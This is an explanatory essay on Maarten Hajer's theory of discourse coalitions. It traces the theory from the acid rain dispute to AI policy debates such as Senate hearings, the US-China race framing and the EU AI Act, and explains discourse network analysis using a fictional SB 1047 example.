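# Maarten Hajer's discourse coalitions in the study of AI risk and AI ethics policy

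## Hajer's theory and the acid rain dispute

A discourse coalition is, roughly, a set of people and organizations who describe a public problem in the same terms, though they may agree on little else. The Dutch political scientist Maarten Hajer developed the concept in the early 1990s to explain how a new way of talking about pollution spread among European governments, and why it changed policy more in some countries than in others. He set out the full theory in *The Politics of Environmental Discourse* (Hajer, 1995) and applied it to the dispute over acid rain in Great Britain and the Netherlands. Van Hulst, Metze and colleagues (2024) call the theory probably the best-known contribution of discourse analysis to the study of policy in their survey of the field, *Discourse, framing and narrative*.

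Hajer opposed the view that policy-making starts from given problems, such as visibly dirty air, and consists of actors with known interests bargaining over who will pay to fix them. British acid rain seemed to fit this view well. Britain's coal-fired power stations emitted sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, critics abroad accused the country of damaging their environment, and the government denied this so stubbornly that Britain became known as "the dirty man of Europe." Hajer's 1993 chapter on the case begins with the usual explanation that the government played for time, using scientific uncertainty as a "fig leaf," because controls would hurt British interests. Hajer thought this explanation incomplete, although some critics still prefer it.

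Hajer argues that before anyone can bargain over acid rain, people have to settle what kind of problem it is. A lake without fish can be read as a local misfortune, a gap in the science or a sign that industrial societies handle pollution badly, and each reading implies a different culprit and remedy. People can also dispute how problems rank. In *Catastrophe as a matter of choice* (1996), her review of the book for Times Higher Education, Anna Bramwell notes that acid rain lost its place as the worst environmental problem after about 1986, when attention moved to global warming, and that the reason is unclear.

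Bramwell also noted that Hajer treats the perception of problems as a social construct, yet writes about sick trees as a plain fact. Bramwell asks whether the catastrophe can be absolute if the problem is relative. The theory can survive this objection if it claims only that trees can be sick whatever anyone says about them, but that their sickness does not determine whether a government will count it, whom the government will blame or how urgently it will act.

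### The main terms

Hajer defines a discourse as an ensemble of ideas, concepts and categories through which people give meaning to social and physical phenomena, and which they produce and reproduce in an identifiable set of practices. This meaning is narrower than the everyday sense of "discussion." A single parliamentary debate can contain several discourses, each of which can also appear in debates in many other places.

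Practices are the routines and settings in which people express a discourse and act on it. In British air pollution control, a typical practice was the private negotiation between an inspector and a plant manager over what the plant could reasonably do. Such a routine embodies the view that pollution is a technical matter, best left to people who know the plant.

A storyline is a short account of a problem that lets people refer to the whole problem without spelling it out. It combines material from many fields into one compelling narrative, and people who use it hope to settle the argument over what the problem is.

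Hajer worded his definition of a discourse coalition in at least three ways. The 1993 version, which the wiki Powerbase reproduces in *Discourse coalition*, covers a set of storylines, the actors who utter them and the practices that "conform to" them, all organized around a discourse. In the 1995 book, the practices are those in which the actors' talk "is based." By 2005, he defined the coalition as a group of actors who share the use of certain storylines "over a particular period of time" within identifiable practices. The last wording appears in *Impending doom or unnecessary panic?* (Funke and colleagues, 2022), a study of polluted mine water in South Africa.

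These differences affect how much influence a group needs to count as a discourse coalition. A coalition has largely got its way if practices already conform to its storyline, but it may have no influence if the practices are only the places where people voice that storyline. The 1995 wording is more useful because it separates a coalition's existence from its success. All three versions require practices, however, so people who merely use the same phrase are not yet a discourse coalition.

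### How a storyline joins unlike actors

A full account of acid rain would cover combustion chemistry, meteorology, soil science, tree physiology and the cost of generating electricity, and nobody is expert in all of these. A storyline reduces the account to a simple claim, such as that smoke from power stations in one country falls as acid in another and kills its fish and trees. A minister can repeat that claim, and a tree physiologist and an energy economist can each connect specialist findings to it without mastering the other's field. People build storylines with familiar rhetorical devices, among which Funke and colleagues list metaphors, victims, villains, heroes and emblems, which are single images that call up the whole account.

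A short account also leaves much open, so people can read it in different ways. Rydin (1999), in *Can We Talk Ourselves into Sustainability?*, described this in debates over sustainable development. One deep green writer dismissed the term as a "political fudge," while others valued it because parties with conflicting interests could find enough common ground in it to develop policies. Rydin also saw a drawback, since an ambiguous term can produce agreement before anyone has examined the underlying conflicts.

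Something similar happened when the Dutch government adopted a "transitions" approach to environmental policy in 2001. In *The transitions storyline in Dutch environmental policy*, Smith and Kern argue that the storyline succeeded because people could easily interpret it to suit existing institutional priorities. This looseness also left the approach open to capture once officials tried to build it into institutions.

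Hajer uses the term "discursive affinity" to explain why people accept a storyline whose technical basis they cannot check. Arguments from different fields can rest on a similar picture of the world, so someone who accepts one finds the others plausible. Examples are the moral argument that people should respect nature, the ecologist's argument that ecosystems are too complex to understand fully, and the economic argument that preventing pollution is cheaper than cleaning it up. None of these follows from the others, but they all support early action, and a listener who knows only the economics may well feel that the ecology "sounds right."

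Whether an argument persuades depends on more than its content. Hajer names credibility, acceptability and trust as the deciding elements. In the reading Funke and colleagues adopt, the claims must be plausible, the position must seem attractive or necessary to its audience, and the audience must trust what lies behind it.

Members of the resulting coalition are connected by common assumptions and lines of analysis, Rydin explains, and some never meet or even know of each other. By contrast, members of the advocacy coalitions described by the American political scientist Paul Sabatier share policy beliefs and coordinate their action. Once a storyline has spread, groups that benefit from it no longer need to press their case, because other people already accept part of it. Anyone who wants to promote a new storyline must first dismantle the old one and confront the interests that rose with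 it.

### Two coalitions in Britain

In the early 1980s, West Germany and the United Kingdom were Western Europe's major producers of sulfur dioxide and took very different approaches to it. According to *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* (1983), a law journal article, British officials did not believe acidification was a serious problem at home, despite reports of damage in some lake areas.

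Hajer identified two coalitions in the British argument. The traditional pragmatists included the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned body that ran the power stations of England and Wales, together with government departments and pollution inspectors. In their storyline, Britain had cleaned up its air since the smogs of the 1950s by taking practical steps as the evidence came in. They therefore thought it wrong to spend large sums on power stations before scientists had shown that British sulfur was doing the damage.

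The ecological modernizers included the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body of expert advisers, the House of Commons Environment Committee, and environmental campaigners. They saw acid rain as proof that the old approach had failed. They argued that tall chimneys had moved the pollution elsewhere and that waiting for certainty would cost more than prevention. The committee, which had a Conservative majority, and the environmental activists had little in common politically, but they told much the same story about acid rain.

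The government at first held its position, calling for more research and staying out of the 1985 agreement in which some twenty countries undertook to cut their sulfur emissions by 30 percent. It changed course in 1986 and established a program of flue gas desulfurization, which uses equipment fitted to power stations to strip sulfur dioxide from the exhaust gases. In *Acid dispersion abatement*, Longhurst, Heath and Gibbs describe the program at its start as planned and coherent.

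Hajer paid as much attention to how officials made decisions as to the growing pressure that made the government give way, whereas an account based on bargaining could stop at the pressure. The old pattern of decision-making was strong. According to Bramwell's summary of the book, Britain left policy to state bodies that dragged their feet over pollution statistics. The country had no consistent nationwide monitoring and no actors concerned with the health of trees, and officials made decisions pragmatically and incrementally. This helps explain how a storyline can last without a strong defence. If no one is responsible for measuring damage to trees, evidence of it will rarely reach the people who want proof before they act.

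### Structuration and institutionalization

Hajer proposed a two-step procedure for measuring the influence of a discourse. Discourse structuration occurs when a discourse starts to dominate the way a social unit (a policy field, a firm or a whole society) conceptualizes the world. Discourse institutionalization occurs when the discourse solidifies in institutional arrangements. An analyst can call a discourse dominant only if it meets both conditions.

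The best evidence of structuration is the language of opponents. Campaigners will use their own vocabulary anyway, but when a reluctant minister has to use it to be taken seriously, the discourse has gained some influence. The best evidence of institutionalization is in laws, budgets, monitoring networks and permit conditions rather than speeches, and in whether officials now follow a different process to make decisions.

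There is fairly good evidence of structuration in Britain by the end of the 1980s. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, whose government had resisted controls for years, told the Royal Society in 1988 that a healthy economy and a healthy environment depended on each other. The national environmental plan that followed in 1990 and its Dutch counterpart both had a photograph of Earth on the cover.

There is much less evidence of institutionalization. The desulfurization program was a real change that involved money and equipment. But the equipment cleaned up gases at the end of the process, and officials could buy it without opening up their decisions or setting targets for the environment itself. The subtitle of Hajer (1995), *Acid rain in Great Britain*, refers to this as "the hidden politics of institutional practice," in which a government can adopt its critics' vocabulary, and even one of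 their demands, while its routines stay much the same.

Dutch policymakers went further in the late 1980s, replacing the incremental approach with critical loads, which are estimates of how much acid deposition an ecosystem can take before it suffers harm. They started from the condition they wanted, such as healthy trees, and worked back to the policy targets that would secure it. Officials who have to meet such targets are working within the new discourse whether or not they believe in it.

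Bramwell complains that Hajer does not really say whether the Dutch approach had started to work, and institutionalization does not guarantee cleaner air. She also describes continental policy-making as more consensual than British policy-making, which she calls oppositional and hence indecisive. With only two countries to compare, it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the discourse and how much from earlier political habits.

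### Ecological modernization and *Captured Futures*

Hajer's 1995 book traces the rise of a discourse called ecological modernization. Its central idea is that societies can solve the environmental crisis within normal politics, because preventing pollution pays. Hajer describes it as a new language in which environmental management appears as a "positive sum game." In the 1970s, many environmentalists treated economic growth itself as the problem, and industry treated environmentalists as a threat. Ecological modernization offered ideas that both groups, as well as governments, could agree on.

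Acid rain mattered to this shift as an emblem, an issue through which people understood environmental problems in general. The dispute was therefore also about "renegotiating the rules and practices of environmental policy-making," as Hajer writes in his encyclopedia entry *Acid Rain* (2020). In *Discourse analysis of environmental policy revisited*, Leipold, Feindt and colleagues find that the new language remains prominent and that people keep reinterpreting it, for instance as the "green," "circular" or "bio-economy."

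In *Captured Futures* (2025), published thirty years after the first book, Hajer and his Utrecht University colleague Jeroen Oomen argue that environmental politics cannot deliver what it promises because ecological modernization has captured the imagination of nearly everyone involved. According to the university's summary, scientists contribute to this by modelling only a small range of possible policies, activists by choosing politically convenient words, and policymakers by preferring safe technological solutions in which nobody loses. One of the book's main examples is the pledge to reach net zero emissions by 2050. *Briefly Noted* (2025), a review in Ethics & International Affairs, reports that Hajer and Oomen consider the pledge a false promise that protects destructive ways of life by relying on carbon capture and other speculative technologies.

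Part of this was already in the 1995 book. Rydin concluded from it that ideas such as sustainable development reach the policy agenda only if they do not fundamentally challenge dominant interests. The larger addition is the analysis of politics as performance. In an interview with Maertens (2025), *Captured futures*, Hajer and Oomen use the term "dramaturgical regime" for the "routinised set of performances and conventions through which politics are enacted." The 1995 theory deals with which storylines people share and in which practices they voice them. The newer analysis also covers who gets to speak with influence, where and to whom. One convention they discuss is the rule that scientific advice should be "policy relevant" but never "policy prescriptive." In their view, this rule helps to keep the public out until experts have defined the problem.

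The book also shifts the theory's focus from the present to the future. In the acid rain case, the coalitions argued about past or ongoing damage. Hajer and Oomen are interested in futures that never come up for discussion. These are harder to document, because an analyst has to show that people could not imagine a future, not just that they rejected it. The book discusses degrowth and the Ecuadorian idea of *buen vivir* (roughly, "living well"), so alternatives plainly exist. The claim is easier to defend if it is about which futures are taken seriously in official settings. Hajer and Oomen also don't think that imagination explains everything. They accept that vested interests capture environmental politics through lobbying and campaign finance, and that fossil fuel companies work hard to secure a place in whatever future governments plan for.

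## Shared storylines compared with shared interests and beliefs

Hajer's view that storylines hold a coalition together competes with two more familiar explanations. People may argue on the same side because they stand to gain from the same outcome, or because they hold the same beliefs about policy. Hajer's case against both comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People in a complex dispute seldom share interests or a full understanding of the problem.
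2. They still argue in concert, by repeating common storylines.
3. Storylines shape what people take their interests to be.
4. Storylines are therefore what binds the coalition.

The third premise matters most. If it were false, each actor might have adopted the storyline separately because it suited a purpose they already had. The coalition would then be a set of actors who pursued their own interests and happened to use the same words, and an analyst could explain what they did without mentioning storylines.

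### The premises one by one

Around the turn of the century, Dutch workers, employers, feminists and rival political parties agreed to introduce a "life-course perspective" into social security, so that the system would anticipate how people want to divide their time between work, care, education and leisure. *Christians, Feminists, Liberals, Socialists, Workers and Employers*, a study of the agreement, describes these groups as an unusual discourse coalition because they interpreted the world so differently.

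The premise is weaker where most speakers share the same interest. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The largest group of witnesses came from technology companies. Their interests are enough to explain why executives praised their own industry's products, but it is more surprising that senators and academics praised them too.

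Leach finds that they often repeated the same accounts of AI, which supports the second premise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told the first hearing that his company hoped to build tools that might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not do this. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, although he had signed a public letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems.

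Leach presents these accounts as industry ideas that senators took up. The cancer example fits that description, but another does not. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, and an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia used the same metaphor two hearings later. They shared a storyline, but it is unclear from the hearings who got it from whom. Leach does not use Hajer's concepts but draws on Steven Lukes, who argued that power can work by shaping what people think they want, and on Langdon Winner's work on assumptions about technological progress.

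It is also unclear how much agreement "in concert" requires. Many people in Washington say the United States is in an AI race with China and must win it, but they draw opposite policy conclusions. At a conference described in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future." Lisa Su, who heads the chipmaker AMD, wanted to spread American technology around the world, and Senator Ted Cruz wanted to put beating China ahead of regulation. People who share a storyline but disagree this much are better described as opponents who have to argue in the same terms. Those shared terms are evidence of what Hajer calls discourse structuration, but they do not by themselves show that the speakers form a coalition.

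The evidence for the third premise is weaker. According to an article in Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor regulating AI change their minds when he mentions China, and start saying that American technology companies need to succeed. If this is accurate, the storyline changed these officials' view of the national interest. But Andreessen opposes such regulation, and the officials may have agreed with him only to be polite. Leach's material provides more direct evidence on a related point. Blumenthal told the second hearing that he did not think a pause in AI development would happen, and compared the situation to a gold rush. The belief that AI is unstoppable seems to have limited the options he considered, which can affect policy even if his interests stay the same.

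### Advocacy coalitions, frames and imaginaries

Studies of AI policy use three related concepts more often than Hajer's to describe what people in a policy dispute have in common.

The concept closest to Hajer's discourse coalition is Sabatier's advocacy coalition, whose members share beliefs and coordinate their actions. In *Discourse Network Analysis*, Leifeld (2017) distinguishes the two by what a researcher has to record. A researcher studying advocacy coalitions records each actor's stance on many policy instruments, while one studying discourse coalitions takes a single issue and records the justifications people give for and against it. In AI policy, a researcher using the first approach would record who supports licensing, audits, export controls and liability rules. A researcher using the second might look only at export controls and record who defends or attacks them by appealing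 to national security, profits or human rights.

This contrast is useful for designing a study, but it makes Hajer's concept look narrower than it is. The people who promoted ecological modernization applied the same reasoning to many issues besides acid rain.

David Lake (2026) applied Sabatier's framework to AI in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. He analyzed 326 position papers that organizations sent to the European Commission in 2020, before it drafted the AI Act. He used fixed rules to pick out sentences that expressed a policy belief, sorted them into themes such as fundamental rights or innovation, and grouped the papers by the weight they gave each theme. This produced six clusters, including one oriented towards rights, one towards industry and one towards technical governance.

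The clusters only partly matched the types of organization. Companies and business associations wrote about 70 percent of the papers in the industry cluster. In the rights cluster, NGOs wrote about 44 percent of the papers and business organizations wrote roughly one in seven. Interests therefore seem to explain much of the pattern, but not all of it. Lake acknowledges that his thesis cannot show that the clusters were advocacy coalitions in Sabatier's full sense. He treats them as analytical labels and does not claim that their members coordinated. His method measures emphasis, so two organizations that wrote equally often about transparency could fall into the same cluster even if they wanted different rules.

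The policy scholars Martin Rein and Donald Schön defined a frame as a story about what needs fixing and how to fix it. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2021) used this definition to study 49 AI policy documents that governments, think tanks, consultancies and other bodies in Europe and the United States published between 2016 and 2018. They found a "governance" frame in which the problem was that a few large companies controlled the development of AI, and the remedy was a more active state and more public involvement.

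Researchers can find a frame in a set of documents without asking who else uses it or where, but a discourse coalition also needs actors and practices. Ulnicane and colleagues show that many organizations told a similar story about corporate power. Their study does not apply Hajer's approach, and they did not set out to establish whether those organizations formed a coalition. They also note that the documents contained little about how to stop vested interests from capturing the recommended process.

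A sociotechnical imaginary, a term from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, is a collective vision, sustained partly by institutions, of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about. It is usually broader than a storyline and need not concern a particular dispute. One example is the American vision of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks, as a finish line that one laboratory will cross first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* contrasts this vision with Chinese government documents that compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. The article does not use the term "imaginary," but Oldenburg and Papyshev do in their work on AI risk. People on opposite sides of a dispute can share an imaginary. For example, people who want to halt work on AGI and people who want to speed it up may both expect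 it to transform the world.

### The objection from interests

A critic of Hajer can accept that people share storylines and still think that interests explain what they do. The race with China is a good example. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argues that technology companies have used the race to win government contracts, lighter regulation and favorable export rules. In 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When OpenAI commented on the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025, it mentioned China more than thirty times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

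The companies' disagreements support the critic's argument even more than their shared language does. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which sells AI models that compete with Chinese ones, wants to keep the best chips out of China. We could make a fair guess at these positions from how each company makes its money, but we could not predict them just from knowing that both talk about a race.

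The article has some credibility because it also criticizes organizations close to its own publisher. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China and chips. But companies may not have created the demand for the story. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war," He and Heeks find that state actors and policy commentators largely drive that narrative because they see AI as a matter of national security. Critics in the same literature say it promotes the interests of technology firms and defense contractors. Both could be true if companies amplified a story that officials were already inclined to believe.

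The second case concerns existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, which resisted regulation by calling for more research into harms that scientists had already found. In his view, AI executives use a new method, drawing attention away from present harms by warning about enormous future ones. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 but did not observe it themselves. At the time, European politicians were negotiating rules on problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that companies had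 designed in the United States.

This sequence of events is suggestive, but it does not establish what the executives intended. Historians of tobacco can point to a December 1953 meeting where company heads agreed on their approach. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that AI executives simply noticed how powerful the story was and used it. He published the argument with AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organization that takes part in this dispute. AlgorithmWatch was one of the 115 groups behind *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first*, a 2021 appeal about the AI Act. But other researchers share his concern. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) classifies the ways large AI companies control the narrative and influence regulation.

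Hajer's defenders can reasonably reply that the objection depends on the third premise, because a story is useful to a lobbyist only if it changes what somebody else wants or thinks possible. A company's interests may explain why it starts telling a story, but not why an official with no shares in the company believes it. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works." Kayser-Bril similarly suggests that politicians and journalists found existential risk easier to relate to than statistical bias.

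A storyline can also restrict the people who use it for gain. Once a chip company accepts the language of national security, it can no longer argue for overseas sales only on commercial grounds. At the Axios conference, Su defended those sales but conceded that the most advanced chips should remain under export controls.

Some people who tell these stories are sincere, as Transformer acknowledges of those who warn about China, but sincere people can also have interests at stake. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a widely read essay about the race to AGI and soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers. He may well believe every word he wrote, and nobody can tell from the text whether the belief or the investment opportunity mattered more.

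Another weakness of the interest explanation is that it can fit almost anything. Critics say companies profit from describing AI as too dangerous for anyone else to handle, and also from describing it as too important to slow down. Each claim may be right in its own period, but a critic who can find a motive for anything a company says about AI has not yet tested the explanation.

### Rights groups and existential-risk groups in Brussels

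Companies are a fairly easy case for the critic because everyone expects them to pursue profit. Civil society organizations are harder for Hajer's theory because one might expect ideas to shape their positions with little influence from money. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, Fenner used such organizations' policy and campaign documents to study how they tried to influence the AI Act. She takes her concepts from research on framing and interest groups and does not test Hajer's theory. She found that traditional digital rights groups put fundamental rights first, while newer groups focused specifically on AI campaigned about existential risk. She attributes the difference to institutional, organizational and financial factors.

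If she is right, organizations shaped the storyline more than it shaped them, which is the reverse of the third premise. A group with a long-standing mandate to defend privacy will probably describe AI as a threat to privacy, and its funders will expect it to. The groups that drafted the 2021 appeal included organizations for disabled people, undocumented migrants and defendants in criminal trials. Each had a mandate that predated the AI Act, and all of them could pursue their mandates under the phrase "fundamental rights". This looks like a discourse coalition, but its members knew what they wanted before they shared a storyline about AI.

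The newer groups are less of a problem for Hajer. People who found an organization to prevent existential risk from AI already accept that the risk is real, and its donors presumably do too. The same may apply to funding for rights work. The European AI & Society Fund's report *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society* was meant to help steer money towards groups that can campaign and litigate over the AI Act, and it starts from a view of which dangers matter, such as remote biometric identification. Money may therefore explain why a group keeps to its message, but donors provided that money because of an earlier storyline.

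Fenner's study still weakens the third premise as a general claim. Storylines may shape interests when people are forming new organizations or have no settled position, as with a senator who is new to AI. They probably have much less influence on interests in an established organization with a mandate, a staff and a budget to protect. A researcher choosing between these accounts for a particular group would need to know whether its founders held their views before it received its first grant.

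### Circularity and independent evidence

Hajer's argument can also become circular. If an analyst puts people in the same coalition because they use the same words, their membership cannot explain why they use those words. The way researchers code texts can hide this problem. Leifeld points out that coding justifications for and against a single proposal tends to produce two opposing coalitions "by design," so researchers learn little from finding two. He recommends asking how coherently each coalition argues and how much common ground they have, because the coding does not determine the answers in advance.

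Hajer's requirement that a coalition have practices helps somewhat, because an analyst can check whether people who share a storyline also work through the same hearings, drafting groups or routines. But a storyline explains behavior only if it helps to predict something besides more talk, such as a vote, a budget or a position on a new issue. The rival explanations lead to different expectations in at least three situations:

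| Situation | If interests bind the coalition | If policy beliefs bind it | If storylines bind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An actor's incentives change | The actor drops the story when it stops paying | The actor keeps the same policy positions | The actor keeps the story, perhaps with new policy demands |
| Staff discuss the issue in private | They treat the story as a tactic | They defend the same policies as in public | They reason in the story's terms, even when they disagree on policy |
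| A person with little at stake hears the story | The person has no reason to act on it | The person accepts it if it fits existing beliefs | The person begins to see a personal or national stake in it |

The few AI cases that resemble the first situation mostly support the explanation based on interests. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* reports that Altman told the Senate in 2023 that regulation was "essential," but was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later, as political power moved towards opponents of regulation. This shows only that he dropped a policy demand, and a supporter of Hajer would want to know whether he also stopped describing AI as dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg did change his story. According to Transformer, he jogged around Tiananmen Square in 2016 while trying to court the Chinese government, and two years later he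 was warning the Senate about Chinese competitors when his company faced new regulation.

Both men run companies, and the interest explanation should work best for people who do. The third situation is a fairer test of Hajer's theory. Researchers could study it by recording legislators' views on AI regulation before and after briefings about China, and then tracking their votes.

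## How discourse coalitions are identified in texts

Researchers look for discourse coalitions in two main ways. Hajer's own method, argumentative discourse analysis, relies on close reading and interviews. In discourse network analysis, its quantitative counterpart, researchers code hundreds or thousands of statements and calculate who agrees with whom. Hajer's method is common in research on storylines. *Assembling the climate story*, a review of such research in climate-related science, found it in 36 of the 55 articles in one dataset.

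### Argumentative discourse analysis

An analyst who follows Hajer starts with documents, such as news reports, position papers and successive drafts of a bill. These provide a chronology and a first list of the ways people describe the problem. The analyst then interviews a few people who know the field well, and after them the central players. Interviews can explain why someone changed position or which meeting mattered, which documents rarely record.

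The analyst then turns to sites of argument, such as hearings and public consultations, where people have to answer one another. In *Diskurzuselemzés és a szakpolitikák vizsgálata*, the Hungarian translation of a 2002 article, Hajer describes politics as a game of positioning played at such sites. He wants analysts to study the activity of arguing rather than the arguments themselves. He quotes the social psychologist Michael Billig, who held that people can understand a statement only if they know which position it opposes. For example, "AI is only a tool" could be a reply to someone who fears that AI will escape human control, or to a company that blames its software for a discriminatory decision.

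Key incidents are events that prompt people to restate or revise their accounts. The March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development is a good candidate. The analyst can compare what people said before and after such an event to see which storylines lasted and who repeated or dropped them.

After identifying the storylines, the analyst examines the practices connected with them. If officials and companies all say that developers should test AI models before release, the analyst asks who runs the tests and whether a bad result can delay a release. Finally, the analyst shows the interpretation to some of the actors. Their objections can reveal a misread phrase or a missing event, but don't by themselves disprove the interpretation, since lobbyists, for example, rarely accept that they are repeating someone else's story.

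The main weakness of this procedure is that two careful analysts can read the same hearing and find different storylines. Hajer seems willing to accept this. He argues that stories deserve interpretation and rejects treating them as raw data to be coded for patterns. Leifeld, by contrast, complains that theories of language and power have produced few systematic accounts that other researchers could replicate, and his method depends on the kind of coding that Hajer distrusts.

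### Discourse network analysis

The basic unit is a statement, a passage in which someone supports or rejects a claim. The coder records the actor, the concept (the claim or justification), the stance and the date. Stance matters because opponents often talk about the same topics. If coders recorded only topics, the analysis would put a group that says nuclear power saves lives on the same side as a group that says it causes cancer, because both talk about health.

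Leifeld derives two main measures from these records. The congruence weight of two actors is the number of concepts on which they take the same stance, and the conflict weight is the number on which they take opposite stances. If N₊(a) is the set of concepts that actor a supports and N₋(a) is the set that a rejects, then for actors a and b:

congruence(a, b) = |N₊(a) ∩ N₊(b)| + |N₋(a) ∩ N₋(b)|

conflict(a, b) = |N₊(a) ∩ N₋(b)| + |N₋(a) ∩ N₊(b)|

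The symbol ∩ gives the concepts that two sets share, and the vertical bars count them. If one actor's stances on four concepts are (+, +, −, none) and another's are (+, −, −, +), they agree on the first and third concepts and disagree on the second, so their congruence is 2 and their conflict is 1. The fourth concept counts toward neither because only one actor mentioned it. Repeated statements usually count once, since how often a newspaper quotes someone depends partly on its journalists.

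Raw congruence favors actors who comment on many concepts, such as ministries and large parties, because they end up agreeing with almost everyone about something. A simple correction is to divide congruence by the average number of concepts the two actors use. In the example, the actors use three and four concepts, so the corrected score is 2 ÷ 3.5, or 0.57. The Jaccard measure, another correction, divides the number of positions the two actors share by the number of different positions they take between them, which gives 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4.

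Researchers then draw a network in which actors with higher scores have stronger ties, and use an algorithm to find groups whose members have many strong ties to each other and few to outsiders. Leifeld treats these groups as advocacy or discourse coalitions, depending on which kind of concept the researcher coded.

The method is particularly good at showing change. Leifeld coded 7,249 newspaper statements by 246 organizations about 68 ways to fix Germany's pension system between 1993 and 2001. In 1997, a single coalition of government actors, trade unions and employers' associations dominated the debate. A rival coalition centered on banks and insurers then grew and had become dominant by 2001, when Germany adopted partial privatization. An analyst relying on interviews would have struggled to reconstruct this shift, because few people accurately remember who agreed with whom years earlier.

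### An example based on SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including written safety plans and the ability to shut a model down. The claims in the table below resemble ones people made about the bill, but the four actors and their stances are fictional. A plus sign means the actor supports the claim, and a minus sign means the actor rejects it.

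| Fictional actor | AI could cause a catastrophe | The bill would drive developers out of California | The bill would harm open-source AI | Companies cannot be left to police themselves | Present harms should come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | + | − | − | + | none |
| Civil rights group | − | none | none | + | + |
| Start-up association | − | + | + | − | + |
| University laboratory | none | none | + | none | + |

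The next table gives the scores for each pair. Its last column shows what happens if a coder changes the rights group's stance on catastrophe from a minus to "none."

| Pair | Congruence | Conflict | Corrected congruence | Corrected congruence after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up association and laboratory | 2 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Rights group and start-up association | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
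| Rights group and laboratory | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Safety institute and rights group | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Safety institute and laboratory | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety institute and start-up association | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the researcher ignores scores below 0.3, the rights group, the start-up association and the laboratory form a cluster, and the safety institute stands alone. After the recoding, the cluster becomes a chain in which the rights group has ties to the safety institute and the laboratory but none to the start-up association.

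Suppose the rights group had said that talk of catastrophe distracts from the people AI already harms. One coder might read this as a denial that catastrophe is likely, while another might read it as only a claim about priorities, which the last column already records. Either coding could be reasonable, so projects often have two people code the same texts and measure how often they agree, although this is expensive.

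The cutoff of 0.3 is also a choice. At 0.25, the safety institute would have had a tie to the rights group from the start. In his pension study, Leifeld used cutoffs between 0.23 and 0.31 for different years to make the diagrams readable. He says there is no general rule for setting them, but he ran the algorithm that finds the groups on the full data.

The list of claims also affects the result. The first four columns contain reasons for or against the bill, and the safety institute and the start-up association disagree on all of them. Leifeld warns that coding justifications tends to produce two camps by design, and this applies here because supporters of a bill usually affirm what its opponents deny. Removing the last column would also leave the rights group halfway between the safety institute and the start-up association, with a score of 0.33 for each. Researchers usually build their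 list of claims as they read, so the first documents can have too much influence on it. Leifeld recommends coding documents in random order and revisiting earlier ones as the list changes.

Agreement in the table also doesn't show that two actors have ever spoken to each other or that they share a purpose. The rights group and the start-up association both want present harms to come first, but the group may want a law against discriminatory software, while the association may only want to stop this bill. The lack of contact matters less for a discourse coalition than for an advocacy coalition, because members of a discourse coalition need not coordinate. The difference in purpose matters for both kinds of coalition, and an analyst can find it only by reading what each actor was arguing against.

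### What each kind of text leaves out

Leifeld notes that when newspapers choose whom to quote, they tend to favor well-funded organizations that matter to many readers. Small campaign groups and think tanks that prefer to work in private may hardly appear. In countries where journalists try to balance the two sides, the smaller side can look larger than it is. Hearings avoid these problems but include only people whom legislators invite, which may be an even narrower selection. Press releases are easy to collect, but important legislators and parties often do not issue them.

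Ohlendorf, Löhr and Markard (2023) combined Hajer's approach with discourse network analysis in *Actors in Multi-Sector Transitions*, a study of hydrogen policy in Germany. They interviewed nine experts, then identified 30 storylines and 139 actors in 179 newspaper articles. They found conflicts over which industries should use hydrogen, how to produce it and whether to import it. They consider the two methods compatible because discourse network analysis captures both the arguments and the actors who share them.

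Coding which actors use which storylines covers two of the three parts of Hajer's definition, but leaves out the practices. A newspaper article can show that a steel company praised hydrogen, but it usually contains little about the routines through which officials decide who gets a subsidy. Researchers could also code the setting of each statement to help them see where a storyline circulates. They would still need observation, interviews or internal records to find out whether anyone acts on it there.

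### Germany's AI debate from 2017 to 2019

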